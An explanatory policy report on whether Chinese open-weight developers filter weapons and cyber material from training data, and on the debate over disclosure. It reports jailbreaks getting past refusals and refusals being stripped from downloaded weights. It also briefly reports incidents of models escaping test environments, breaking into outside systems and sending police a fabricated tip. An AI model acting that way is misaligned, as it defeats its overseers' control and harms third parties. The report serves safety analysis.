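# Hazardous-Data Filtering and Risk Disclosure by Chinese Open-Weight AI Developers

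## Open weights, training-data filters and risk reports

Hazardous-data filtering removes material useful for weapons or attacks from an AI model's training data, so that the model never learns it. The material concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and, increasingly, cyberattacks. Filtering matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, because developers have few other ways to limit how people use them after release. Chinese companies publish many of the most capable open-weight models. Until the autumn of 2026 they disclosed little about whether they filtered out such material, and then several announced filters for offensive cyber data within a few weeks of each other. Observers disagree about what the earlier silence meant and how much the new announcements cover.

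### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The biggest models have trillions of weights. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a newsletter post about its successor. A developer can keep the file of weights on its own servers and let customers send requests through a website or an API (a connection by which other programs use the model), or it can put the file online.

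Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese AI, defines open-weight models as those whose weights are free to download, use and modify. People often loosely call such models "open source", but many specialists reserve that term for releases that include the training data and code, which the brief describes as uncommon. This matters for filtering because a person who downloads only the weights cannot inspect the training data and has to rely on the developer's word for what it contained.

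On a hosted service, the developer can see incoming requests, close abusive accounts, correct a fault for every user at once, and switch the model off if it proves dangerous. It can do none of this for a copy that somebody has already downloaded. The developer may issue a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and the old files remain on other people's disks. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* describes the developer as having "less ability" to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards once the files have spread widely, but for the copies themselves the loss is close to total. The developer still has the licence, which restrains only people who care about the law.

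The safeguards that a host runs around a model also stay behind when someone downloads the weights, because they are separate software on the host's machines. They include classifiers (small programs that read each request and answer and block the bad ones), account monitoring, and rules about who gets access. DeepSeek, probably the best known of the Chinese developers, accounts for this in the risk policy it published on 3 December 2026. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that DeepSeek's approval of a model for its website or API does not carry over to publication of the weights, because filters on the online service need not accompany a copy that runs elsewhere. DeepSeek also undertakes to test candidates for open release without service-level safeguards, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable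 model weights* (2026) reports, since a downloader could run them that way. Another company that hosts the model can choose to add its own filters.

Many users also want independence from the developer. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* reports that the financial technology company Revolut put 2,000 engineers to work with a Chinese model on its own servers. Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* describes how, in the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. When Hugging Face tried to use AI to investigate, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model. Hall also cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter,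 a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight.

### The developers and their current models

DeepSeek's explanation of its training methods for users describes the company as a research team that explores artificial general intelligence and takes an open-source approach. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) listed a revision of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash among the newest open models in October. V4.1 Flash was still handling large volumes of live traffic at the start of December, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*.

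The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* calls Alibaba's Qwen the most downloaded open-weight family in the world. Unlike earlier Qwen flagships, Qwen4-Max launched with closed weights, on 16 November (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). The newest Qwen model that people can download is Qwen4-35B-A3B, a much smaller model released on 4 December and designed for local use (TechNode, 2026, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*).

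Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, is open-weight too.

Z.ai is the international name of Zhipu AI, which drew wide attention in June when its GLM-5.2 reached the global top three on a major benchmark (Shen, *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*, 2026). Its open-weight flagship is the next model, GLM-5.3. Subscribers to Z.ai's coding service have had access to GLM-5.4 since 23 November (TechNode, *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context*, 2026), but Z.ai says it will publish the weights only when it has finished "hardening" the model for safety, and it has set no date. Xataka suspects a commercial motive as well, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay each reason explains.

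Tencent introduced Hy4 on 4 November. In its announcement, Tencent (2026) said it planned to release the weights and accompanying safety documents "in the coming days".

Three of the five developers have announced filters for offensive cyber material: Moonshot for K3.1 Pro, Tencent for Hy4 and, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*, Alibaba for Qwen4-Max. Qwen4-Max is closed, so the announcement alone doesn't show whether the filters also apply to Alibaba's small open model.

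### Where each protection enters training

Developers train a model in stages, and a different protection is possible at each.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer collects a huge corpus of web pages, books, articles and computer code, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model tries to predict each token from those before it, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Predicting the next word of a chemistry textbook well requires some knowledge of chemistry, so the weights come to encode that knowledge. The procedure does not store documents as such, though a model can end up reproducing passages that appear many times in the corpus.

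Mid-training repeats this training on selected specialised text, such as code, mathematics or scientific papers, to improve the model in areas the developer chooses. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding it for behaving well. Much of this now happens in reinforcement-learning environments, which are sets of tasks that the model practises and is rewarded for completing. For instance, it might receive a faulty program and earn a reward when its repair passes the tests.

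A developer can filter at all of these stages, by removing documents from the corpus in pretraining and mid-training and removing practice tasks in post-training. Filtering the tasks matters because a model rewarded for finding security holes thousands of times learns a skill that filtering text would not have prevented. Moonshot found cyber content in both the mid-training text and the practice tasks for K3.1 Pro, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

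In post-training, the developer pairs harmful requests with polite refusals and trains the model until it declines requests of that type in general. This refusal behavior is a model-level safeguard, stored in the weights and distributed with them. The host adds controls last, after training, and these are not distributed with the weights.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) divides protections into those that limit a model's dangerous capabilities, those that align its behaviour, those that control it from outside and those that govern access to it. It rules out the last two for open weights. That leaves filtering and related methods, which limit capabilities, and refusals, which depend on aligning the model's behaviour.

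A refusal changes what the model does with a request and leaves what it has learned in place. The chemistry is still there, which is why people can get at it with a jailbreak, meaning a prompt that draws out an answer the model would otherwise withhold, or by altering the downloaded weights until the model stops refusing. Dombrowski and colleagues give a rough measure that makes the difference easy to see. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability as

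accuracy on weapons-related test questions × compliance rate,

where the compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gets 70% of the questions right and complies with 5% of harmful requests. The product is 3.5%, which looks safe. Now somebody strips out the refusals and compliance rises to 95%. The product jumps to 66.5%. If filtering had instead held accuracy down to 30%, close to the 25% that blind guessing earns on questions with four options, the same tampering would yield 28.5%, and most of that would be luck. Refusals act on the second factor, which a downloader can change. Filtering acts on the first.

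Filtering training data does not permanently keep hazardous knowledge out of a model. A downloader who has the missing material can train the model on it, or paste a document into the prompt and ask for help with it. The model may also work some things out from general knowledge that no developer would want to remove. Filtering makes the attacker supply the expertise, which is a real obstacle for a novice but a much smaller one for a specialist. A related technique, unlearning, is meant to erase knowledge a model has already acquired, but Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which further training restored the "unlearned" abilities.

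### Two kinds of filtering

Nearly every developer filters its data, but filtering "harmful" text can mean two different things. Content-safety filtering removes pornographic, violent, abusive or politically prohibited text, mostly so that the model will not produce such text. Hazardous-data filtering removes text that would teach someone how to do serious damage.

Content-safety filters and filters for offensive cyber material remove different texts. A content-safety filter has no reason to remove a lawful training manual for penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own networks and report the weak points, but a filter for offensive cyber material may well remove it. Tencent lists penetration testing among the subjects it filtered for Hy4, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. A content-safety filter would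 remove an erotic short story, but the other filter would keep it because it contains no information about weapons.

When a developer writes that it removed "harmful" or "unsafe" content from its training data, readers cannot infer that it removed anything about pathogens or software exploits. The developer's examples or named categories usually show what kind of content it means.

### What developers publish about a model

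The fullest public account of a model is normally its technical report, a long paper that covers the model's design, its training data in general terms, the stages of training and the results on standard tests. The developer decides what to include. A model card is much shorter and appears on the page from which people download the weights, such as Qwen's Hugging Face page for Qwen4-35B-A3B. It typically covers what the model is for, how to run it, its licence and its main scores. Some developers also issue a system card, which covers safety tests and the safeguards around the model. Tencent promised system cards for Hy4.

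Maier warns that people should read the K3.1 Pro announcement as a launch post, since it consists mostly of benchmark gains. He adds that nobody outside the company can check the figures until it releases the weights.

A developer that wanted outsiders to be able to judge its hazardous-data filtering would need to report five things.

1. **What it filtered.** This means the fields (biology, chemistry, nuclear, cyber) and where the line ran within each. "Offensive cyber content" might mean working attack code only, or every textbook on reverse engineering, and defenders lose far more in the second case.
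2. **By what method.** Lists of keywords, trained classifiers and human reviewers make different mistakes. A full account would estimate how much hazardous text slipped through and how much harmless text the filter threw away.
3. **At which stage.** A filter on mid-training text or practice tasks leaves alone whatever the model picked up in pretraining. That matters for models like K3.1 Pro, which according to Maier rests on the same base as Kimi K3.
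4. **How much it removed**, in documents or tokens and as a share of the whole, for each field separately.
5. **What tests showed.** The informative comparison is between the filtered model and an otherwise identical one without the filter, on a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help with a serious attack as opposed to whether it refuses to. The developer should run it with refusals removed as well as intact, and should also report what the filter cost in ordinary ability.

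Once outsiders have the weights, they can fill some of the gaps in the fifth item by running their own dangerous-capability tests, though they will seldom have an unfiltered version of the model for comparison. For the first four items, they must rely almost entirely on what the developer chooses to write.

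## Three views of what Chinese developers leave unreported

Readers disagree about what to conclude when a Chinese developer publishes little about hazardous material. Some think the developer should have removed the material before publishing the weights and explained how. Others think the safeguards that matter are those around a running model, which are the responsibility of whoever runs it, and that open models make everyone's software safer. Still others accept that AI is dangerous but object to criticism aimed at Chinese firms when American firms also deserve a lot of it. These positions are compatible, and several of the developers hold more than one.

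### The case for removing dangerous knowledge before release

This argument starts from the fact that developers cannot recall a model once they publish its weights. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, using requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but simple jailbreaks got past the refusals almost every time. The researchers point out that nobody can patch copies of open weights, so a jailbreak posted on social media keeps working for as long as people run that version. They conclude that developers have to get security right before release.

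Struppek and colleagues do not call for data filtering, and their argument supports it only with one further step. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), provides that step in its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It notes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreak prompts. The developer can therefore still limit only the model's knowledge.

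Some models also have few refusals to strip out. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive cyber and in dual-use biology, meaning biology that can serve medicine or weapons. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relies on TechCrunch's reporting. Outsiders can discover missing refusals within days of a release by prompting the model. A missing filter is harder to detect, because a wrong answer about a pathogen might mean that the developer removed the relevant papers or only that the model is weak at biology, so people who want filtering also want developers to document it.

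*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight AI, proposes putting the burden of proof on developers, who would open their models only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be mitigated. It rejects precedent and commercial pressure as reasons for opening them. Under that rule, a company that removed every dangerous paper from its corpus without saying so would be no better placed than one that removed nothing, since neither has shown any evidence. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, some judgments about what is safe to open may be wrong, and a model wrongly judged safe would then spread across the world.

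The case for filtering has supporters in China too. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told the reporters Ding and Anderson in November that stripping offensive cyber material from training is a good way to make open-weight models harder to misuse. He called it "a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but it's not perfect", and said no existing method could eliminate the risk completely. This is probably the most defensible argument for filtering, which is fairly inexpensive and makes misuse harder even if a determined specialist gets through. In August, Xiaojian Li was one of two guests on *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). It covered what 60 system cards reveal about safety testing, the value of third-party evaluation, and a "worrying turn" toward closed benchmarks, whose questions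 are private, so outsiders cannot rerun them to check the scores.

Ding and Anderson quote Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, telling an audience in Hong Kong that the cyber ability of models, "and soon the bio ability", will reach a threshold where real harm is possible. If he is right that cyber risk comes first, the filters that Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba announced in the autumn address the more immediate danger, and developers have little time left to decide what to do about biology.

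The main difficulty is that filtering out attack techniques also makes a model less useful to the people who defend networks, who need to know the same techniques. Developers might also worry that an attacker could learn from a detailed account of what they removed exactly what to put back. That worry applies to a list of documents, but hardly to disclosing the fields, the stage of training and the share of text removed, which is most of what outsiders are asking for.

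### The case for leaving safety to whoever runs the model

Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the harness, the software around a language model that lets it act. A model on its own only produces text, so if asked how to look for weak points in a network, it will write a few paragraphs. With the same weights and a harness that can run commands, it can scan the network, read the results, choose a target and try again if the first attempt fails.

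On this view, the most important controls are those set by whoever runs the model. Avijit Ghosh, who leads technical AI policy research at Hugging Face, told Hall that "safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model". He pointed to the permissions an AI agent receives and to sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments for agents to work in. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists the work a company takes on when it runs a model on its own machines: access controls, logging, monitoring, red-team testing (hiring people to attack the system and find its faults) and enforcing its own policies. People who hold this view consider a missing paragraph about training data a minor gap. For example, a hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes, with no internet connection and no ability to run code, gets little benefit from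 a filter on malware.

The other half of the case, which The Indian Express reports Moonshot making, is that publishing weights can make software safer because more organisations can then look for flaws in the programs they run, including old ones that few people check. The best example so far is Hugging Face, which turned to a Chinese open model in the summer after American models refused to do part of the investigation of a break-in at the company. Researchers face the same obstacle. Foerster says some providers of closed models offer special access to people who study defence, but academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

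Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from obtaining similar abilities. He also questions leaving a few companies in control of the most powerful systems.

Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, makes a similar-sounding argument about a different worry. According to Semafor, she thinks "who owns and operates" the server a model runs on matters much more than who made the model. That should reassure an American firm that fears its customers' data will end up in China. It doesn't ease concerns about weapons or hacking, because the worry there is that a malicious stranger owns the server.

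The weakness of leaving safety to the deployer, which works when the deployer is a hospital or a bank, is that the deployer may be the attacker. According to Ding and Anderson, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. If the hackers ran their own copies, they were the deployers and could not be expected to restrict themselves. If they used DeepSeek's hosted service, the company's own controls failed to stop them.

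Well-meaning deployers may also struggle to contain a model. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a testing environment run by the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, although it did not go on to attack other companies' websites. An ordinary business should not assume that it can contain a model better than specialists who test dangerous ones.

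The claim that openness improves security is harder to judge, since attackers and defenders can download the same model and much depends on who acts faster. The old, neglected systems that Moonshot gives as an example would benefit most from cheap automated inspection, but if nobody is left to fix them, a flaw that an attacker finds may stay open for years.

DeepSeek seems to doubt that deployers can provide all the necessary safeguards, because its December policy commits it to testing the models it is considering for open release with no service-level safeguards in place. That test would have little point if the company expected every deployer to add its own safeguards.

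Even someone who fully accepts this position has a reason to want more disclosure. Deployers need to know what a model can do to choose permissions, monitoring and isolation, and most cannot run their own tests of whether it helps with pathogens or software exploits. If developers give them this responsibility without the test results, they can't carry it out well.

### The case that the complaint singles out Chinese firms

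Li Yang, a columnist for the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gives the clearest statement of this case in *Dividing AI into 'virtuous' West, 'sinister' others risky algorithm* (2026), a reply to a Guardian article that warned Britain against cheap Chinese AI. He accepts that there are legitimate safety concerns but wants people to base them on technical evidence. As evidence of his own, he says that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's Claude sent Philadelphia police a fabricated homicide tip, Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during security testing, and Meta's Muse Spark exploited a hole in a third party's service. He concludes that Britain should scrutinise AI, but that the scrutiny "should not be discriminatory". He also suspects a commercial motive, because cheap open models threaten an American business built on subscriptions and expensive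 computing.

Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, describes a similar attitude in Beijing. In the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she says China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. According to the same episode, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the pace of the most advanced AI, China Daily called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit".

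Li Yang's column does not discuss training data, but his reasoning can support the case against the filtering complaint. That case rests on four points: that closed American models can also be jailbroken, that open models trail the most capable closed ones, that Chinese law already regulates training data, and that the best-known comparisons come from a rival government.

The American incidents Li Yang lists mostly involve models that overstepped their limits during tests, which is a different failure from helping a user who asks for a weapon. They do show that a company's nationality and reputation don't guarantee safety. But outsiders know about several of them because the companies disclosed them, so they are an odd argument for asking anyone to disclose less. The comparison also omits that only the developer of a closed model, whatever its nationality, can still step in after release.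 NIST's remark about circumventing safeguards applies equally to American open models, so the fair standard would be to ask every open-weight developer, American or Chinese, for the same information.

Li Yang also says organisations can download Chinese models and inspect them. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because downloading the weights lets organisations study how a model behaves but not see its training data.

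Chinese open-weight models lag behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models anywhere. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) acknowledges that the model "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the most recent frontier models on cyber tasks. But UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro only four to seven months behind.

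How reassuring that is depends on what one compares the open model with. Suppose a closed model becomes able to guide a novice through a serious attack in January, and its developer protects it with classifiers and account checks. An open model reaches the same level in June, five months behind the frontier, and the novice can then get that help without any checks. The useful comparison is therefore with the best unguarded help already available to an attacker, and a model far behind the frontier can still add to that.

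Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes Chinese regulation of AI services hosted within China as unusually well developed, especially on political censorship and monitoring. This is good evidence that Chinese developers work under rules, but weaker evidence that those rules cover pathogens and exploits, or copies of their models run abroad.

The suspicion of CAISI is understandable, since it belongs to a government that, Semafor reports, is threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms. However, UK AISI took part in the Kimi K3 assessment, and SaferAI and FAR.AI, which are not government bodies, raised their own concerns about Chinese models' safeguards. CAISI has also published findings that help the Chinese side. It noted that GLM-5.2 appears potentially more robust against jailbreaks than other Chinese open models it had evaluated, and the joint finding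 that Kimi K3 falls well short of the frontier is some of the best support for the argument from lag. It would be awkward to rely on that finding while dismissing CAISI's other findings as the work of a rival.

### Developers that hold parts of several views

Moonshot defends openness in the same announcement where it says it filters cyber material. It connects the two by saying that it aims not to publish weights that would push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Because this limit is relative to the frontier, a literal reading would allow a company whose models trail the best closed ones to release almost anything. Moonshot evidently went further than its wording required, since K3 already trailed the frontier and Moonshot filtered the successor anyway.

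Z.ai took a different approach with GLM-5.3 in August. It announced that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai published the model's scores on two cyber benchmarks and had vetted security partners evaluate it. Ding and Anderson add that Z.ai alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems. Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which places almost no conditions on use.

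The delay makes most sense as a head start for defenders. A bank that learns of a flaw on the first day can fix it before attackers have the model that finds it. This is consistent with the idea that open models protect people, as long as defenders get access first. But a head start helps only with flaws found in those two weeks, and from the fifteenth day Z.ai had no more control over GLM-5.3 than any other publisher of weights. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most cyber-capable models, and the requirement does not expire. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* concludes that the release lent credibility to both sides of the argument over open models, which seems right.

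According to the account above, Alibaba filtered Qwen4-Max and also kept its weights closed. Supporters of filtering could ask for little more protection against misuse of that model, but people who wanted to run it on their own machines cannot. Tencent plans to publish Hy4's weights after filtering, and its chief AI scientist openly discusses a threshold of harm.

The precautions these companies have taken are inconsistent with the view that Chinese developers are indifferent to risk. But the precautions do not clarify what the companies removed from earlier models, or whether they removed anything about biology, chemistry or nuclear weapons.

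### The five questions in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to matters of fact, which outsiders can check to very different degrees.

1. Does a developer's silence mean that it removed nothing? Supporters of filtering tend to assume so, and under the rule in *Beyond the Binary* the answer makes no practical difference, since an undocumented filter gives nobody grounds for confidence. A defender of the Chinese firms can reply that companies everywhere leave routine work out of their reports, and that Chinese rules may require some checks in any case. The developers' own documents and the wording of those rules are the places to look.

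2. Do tests matter if the developer does not publish them? Private tests may still change what a company does, for instance by delaying a release. But a deployer cannot plan around a result that nobody has shared, and outsiders who test the weights themselves can only do so once it is too late to withdraw them.

3. How much do the models know that would help with a serious attack? If the answer is very little, a missing filter is mostly a problem of bookkeeping. The argument from lag needs a version of this answer, and it has to hold against a fixed threshold of harm as well as against the latest American model.

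4. How well do the safeguards hold? Someone who relies on refusals needs them to survive both jailbreaks and altered weights. Someone who relies on deployers needs sandboxes and monitoring to work in ordinary companies. The complaint about unfair treatment raises a further question, which is whether Chinese models do worse than American ones under the same tests.

5. Does filtering help? Xiaojian Li expects a partial benefit at a reasonable cost. The strongest reply is that filtering might weaken defenders, who use models openly and for routine work, more than it weakens attackers, who can add the missing material back. Only a comparison between filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model can show how much ability a filter removes, and it would take a further test, in which somebody tries to restore that ability, to show how long the effect lasts.

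## What the technical reports say was removed from training data

Until October 2026, the main public record of what Chinese developers removed from their training text was their own technical reports. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai explain in these reports how they made their corpora less repetitive, better written and richer in facts. Where they describe choosing web text and code for pretraining, they mention no filter for biological, chemical, nuclear or offensive cyber material. They also mention none there for pornographic, violent or politically prohibited text, although they very likely used one, so the lack of any mention of a filter for hazardous material may not mean that they didn't use one.

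### The filters that developers name

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) mentions removing only redundant text from the model's training corpus of 14.8 trillion tokens. It describes the corpus in about a paragraph. Compared with V2, DeepSeek raised the share of mathematics and code, added languages beyond English and Chinese, and refined its processing "to minimize redundancy while maintaining corpus diversity".

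A month later, DeepSeek added some detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on a reasoning model built on V3's base model, the version produced by pretraining. DeepSeek writes that it trained the base model only on plain web pages and e-books and did not intentionally add synthetic (model-written) text. It refers readers to an appendix for its handling of contamination, which usually means test questions leaking into training data and inflating scores.

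*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) names one filter for web text, which removed "batched auto-generated and templated content", pages that software produces in bulk from a pattern. DeepSeek says it did this to avoid model collapse, a loss of quality in models that learn from other models' output. It otherwise largely kept V3's pre-processing. DeepSeek gives more detail about what it added: a larger multilingual corpus to capture "long-tail knowledge", meaning facts that few documents contain, and long documents, with priority for scientific papers and technical reports.

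Those additions make the missing information about filters more important, because a detailed method for growing a pathogen or making a toxic compound is more likely to appear in a scientific paper than on an ordinary web page. DeepSeek's own tests also suggest that its biggest model retains far more obscure facts than its predecessor. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, V4-Pro's base model answered 55.2% correctly, against 28.3% for V3.2's. Size probably explains much of the gain, since V4-Flash, a much smaller model trained on nearly as much text, got 30.1%. The test doesn't measure knowledge of weapons, but a model that retains more rare facts will also retain more rare hazardous facts if its corpus contains them.

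*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a training corpus of 15.5 trillion tokens, drawn from web text, code, mathematics and "knowledge". Moonshot says it carried out "rigorous correctness and quality validation" in each domain and mostly processed the data using the methods of an earlier model, Kimi K1.5. Checks for correctness and quality would not remove an accurate, well-written protocol for making a nerve agent.

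*GLM-5* (2026) describes changes that Z.ai made to the data pipeline it had used for GLM-4.5, mostly to find more good text or sort it better. Z.ai added a classifier to find high-quality web pages that its standard classifiers miss. It trained another on Wikipedia entries and examples labelled by a language model, to find pages with useful facts among text of medium or low quality. For code, it took fresh copies of the major code-hosting sites and collected more web pages that contain code, which together raised the number of unique tokens by 28% after near-duplicates were removed. It also corrected records that misidentified files and trained classifiers for less common programming languages such as Scala, Swift and Lua.

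| Report | Date | Filters and checks named for pretraining text | Weapons-relevant material |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | December 2024 | Reduction of repeated text | None in the section on data construction |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | January 2025 | Handling of contamination | None in the description of the base model's data |
| *Kimi K2* | July 2025 | Correctness and quality checks; fidelity checks on text that a model had rephrased | None in the section on pretraining data |
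| *GLM-5* | February 2026 | Classifiers for quality, factual knowledge and programming language; removal of near-duplicate code | None in the paragraphs on web text and code |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | June 2026 | Removal of bulk auto-generated and templated pages; otherwise largely V3's steps | None in the section on data construction |

The last column covers only the passages about pretraining data, and a developer can describe a filter elsewhere in the report. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes Beam's pretraining filters in the chapter on safety training. The table of contents of DeepSeek's V4 report lists no chapter on safety, but another chapter could still mention a filter.

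Beam's developers also describe their filtering clearly, in two sentences. They write that they filtered pretraining data for "harmful content", and specify that they removed sexual and other content "not safe for work", along with sensitive personal data and near-duplicate text. They add that future filtering will include "tailored proactive detection for individual harms", which implies that they did not yet have a filter aimed at particular harms. The Chinese developers' data passages leave open whether those developers had one.

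### How much developers disclose about pretraining in general

Developers of open-weight models, Chinese and American alike, disclose little about any aspect of their pretraining data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored the documentation of 41 models, or groups of models documented together, against 24 yes-or-no criteria from Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. The criteria cover topics such as the data's sources, processing and contents, and the computing power used in training. The 27 open-weight entries averaged 5.2 points out of 24, and none scored above 10. The other 14, whose developers also publish training code and data or enough information to reproduce them, all scored between 14 and 18. Islam and Zaman acknowledge that part of this gap follows from how the two groups are defined.

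DeepSeek's disclosure has shrunk over time. Its first three entries each met six criteria, V3 met five, V3.2 met four, and V4-Flash, the latest, met three. Alibaba's Qwen fell from five to three, stayed at three for another release, and returned to five with Qwen3. The American families have not improved consistently either. Meta's Llama went from ten to six to eight, Google's Gemma fell from five to four, and Microsoft's Phi rose from five to nine before falling to three. Islam and Zaman did not score Kimi or GLM (the "K2" in their list is an unrelated model from LLM360).

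Their criteria do not single out hazardous-data filtering, so a developer could score well and still have removed nothing dangerous. The scores do show how little many developers disclose about data processing in general. Only 14 of the 27 open-weight entries got credit for explaining the purpose of their data processing, ten for describing the methods and six for the techniques. If about half of these developers don't adequately explain what their processing was for, it is less striking that their reports don't mention one particular filter.

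References to older reports make the record harder to follow. To learn how DeepSeek processed V4's data, a reader has to go back to the V3 report. Kimi K2's report refers back to Kimi K1.5's, and GLM-5's to GLM-4.5's. Phrases like "largely follow" and "most data processing pipelines" don't specify which steps changed, so a developer could add or drop a filter between versions without publishing a false statement. Islam and Zaman gave a later model credit for an earlier document only if the developer said the document still applied. They recommend that each release list which earlier descriptions remain valid and which have changed, which would take one line for a hazardous-data filter.

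### How strong the evidence from silence is

Islam and Zaman treat a zero as a gap in the documents and do not infer from it that a developer skipped a practice. That is a sensible rule for grading documentation, but someone deciding whether to rely on a model has to estimate whether its training data was filtered. An omission is weaker evidence against filtering the more often developers that do filter leave it out of their reports.

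Almost every developer that didn't filter will say nothing, because few companies announce what they haven't done. If we treat that as certain, Bayes' rule reduces to

odds of a filter after silence = odds before × share of filtering developers that would not mention it.

Suppose a reader starts out 30% confident that a company filtered weapons material out of its training data, and the company's report doesn't mention filtering. If nine in ten companies that filter would leave it out of their reports, the reader's confidence should fall only to about 28% (from odds of 3 to 7 to odds of 2.7 to 7). If only one in ten would leave it out, it should fall to about 4% (odds of 0.3 to 7). The 30% is invented, but the comparison shows that people who disagree about what silence means mostly disagree about the share of filtering companies that would leave it out.

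There are good reasons to think the share was high, at least for the earlier reports. The same passages don't mention content-safety filters, which nearly every developer uses and which Chinese rules give these companies particular reason to use, so the passages are evidently not complete lists of what the developers removed. Technical reports are also written mostly for other model builders. DeepSeek gives V4's learning rates and the exact range to which it limited certain internal values during training, but it doesn't say how much of its corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens came from web pages, papers or code. Companies that compete on data have a commercial reason not to disclose such details.

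The main reason to think the share was low is that a filter for weapons material is less routine than one for pornography and reflects well on the company. Moonshot and Tencent publicised their filters for offensive cyber material at launch in the autumn of 2026, and a company that filtered out pathogen research in 2025 would have had a similar reason to publicise it. But public concern about the hacking abilities of AI models grew a great deal during 2026, so those announcements may be a poor guide to what companies would have announced in 2024. The absence of any mention in DeepSeek's V4 report from June 2026 is therefore stronger evidence that no such filter was used than its absence in the V3 report from December 2024.

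The computing power required is a weak explanation for why a company might not have filtered its training data at all. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that researchers recently developed a multi-stage filter that took less than 1% of the computing power they then used to train the model. The same paper describes two more serious obstacles. It is still unclear how well filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them. A developer may also discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter failed, and may then have to start again. A company racing to release its next model could reasonably worry about both.

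When a report's data passages don't mention a dedicated filter for hazardous text, it seems modestly less likely that the developer had one. This doesn't show that the developer removed nothing hazardous, because some hazardous text is removed unintentionally.

### What a quality filter removes by accident

General quality filters can remove most of a dataset. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares models trained on web text after different amounts of cleaning. One of its datasets, DCLM-Baseline, keeps only 2.1% of the original pool after removing duplicates and filtering pages with a classifier that scores their quality. The other filters it tests keep between 13% and about 50%. A developer that used a filter as strict as DCLM-Baseline's would discard most pages on every subject, including explosives and malware.

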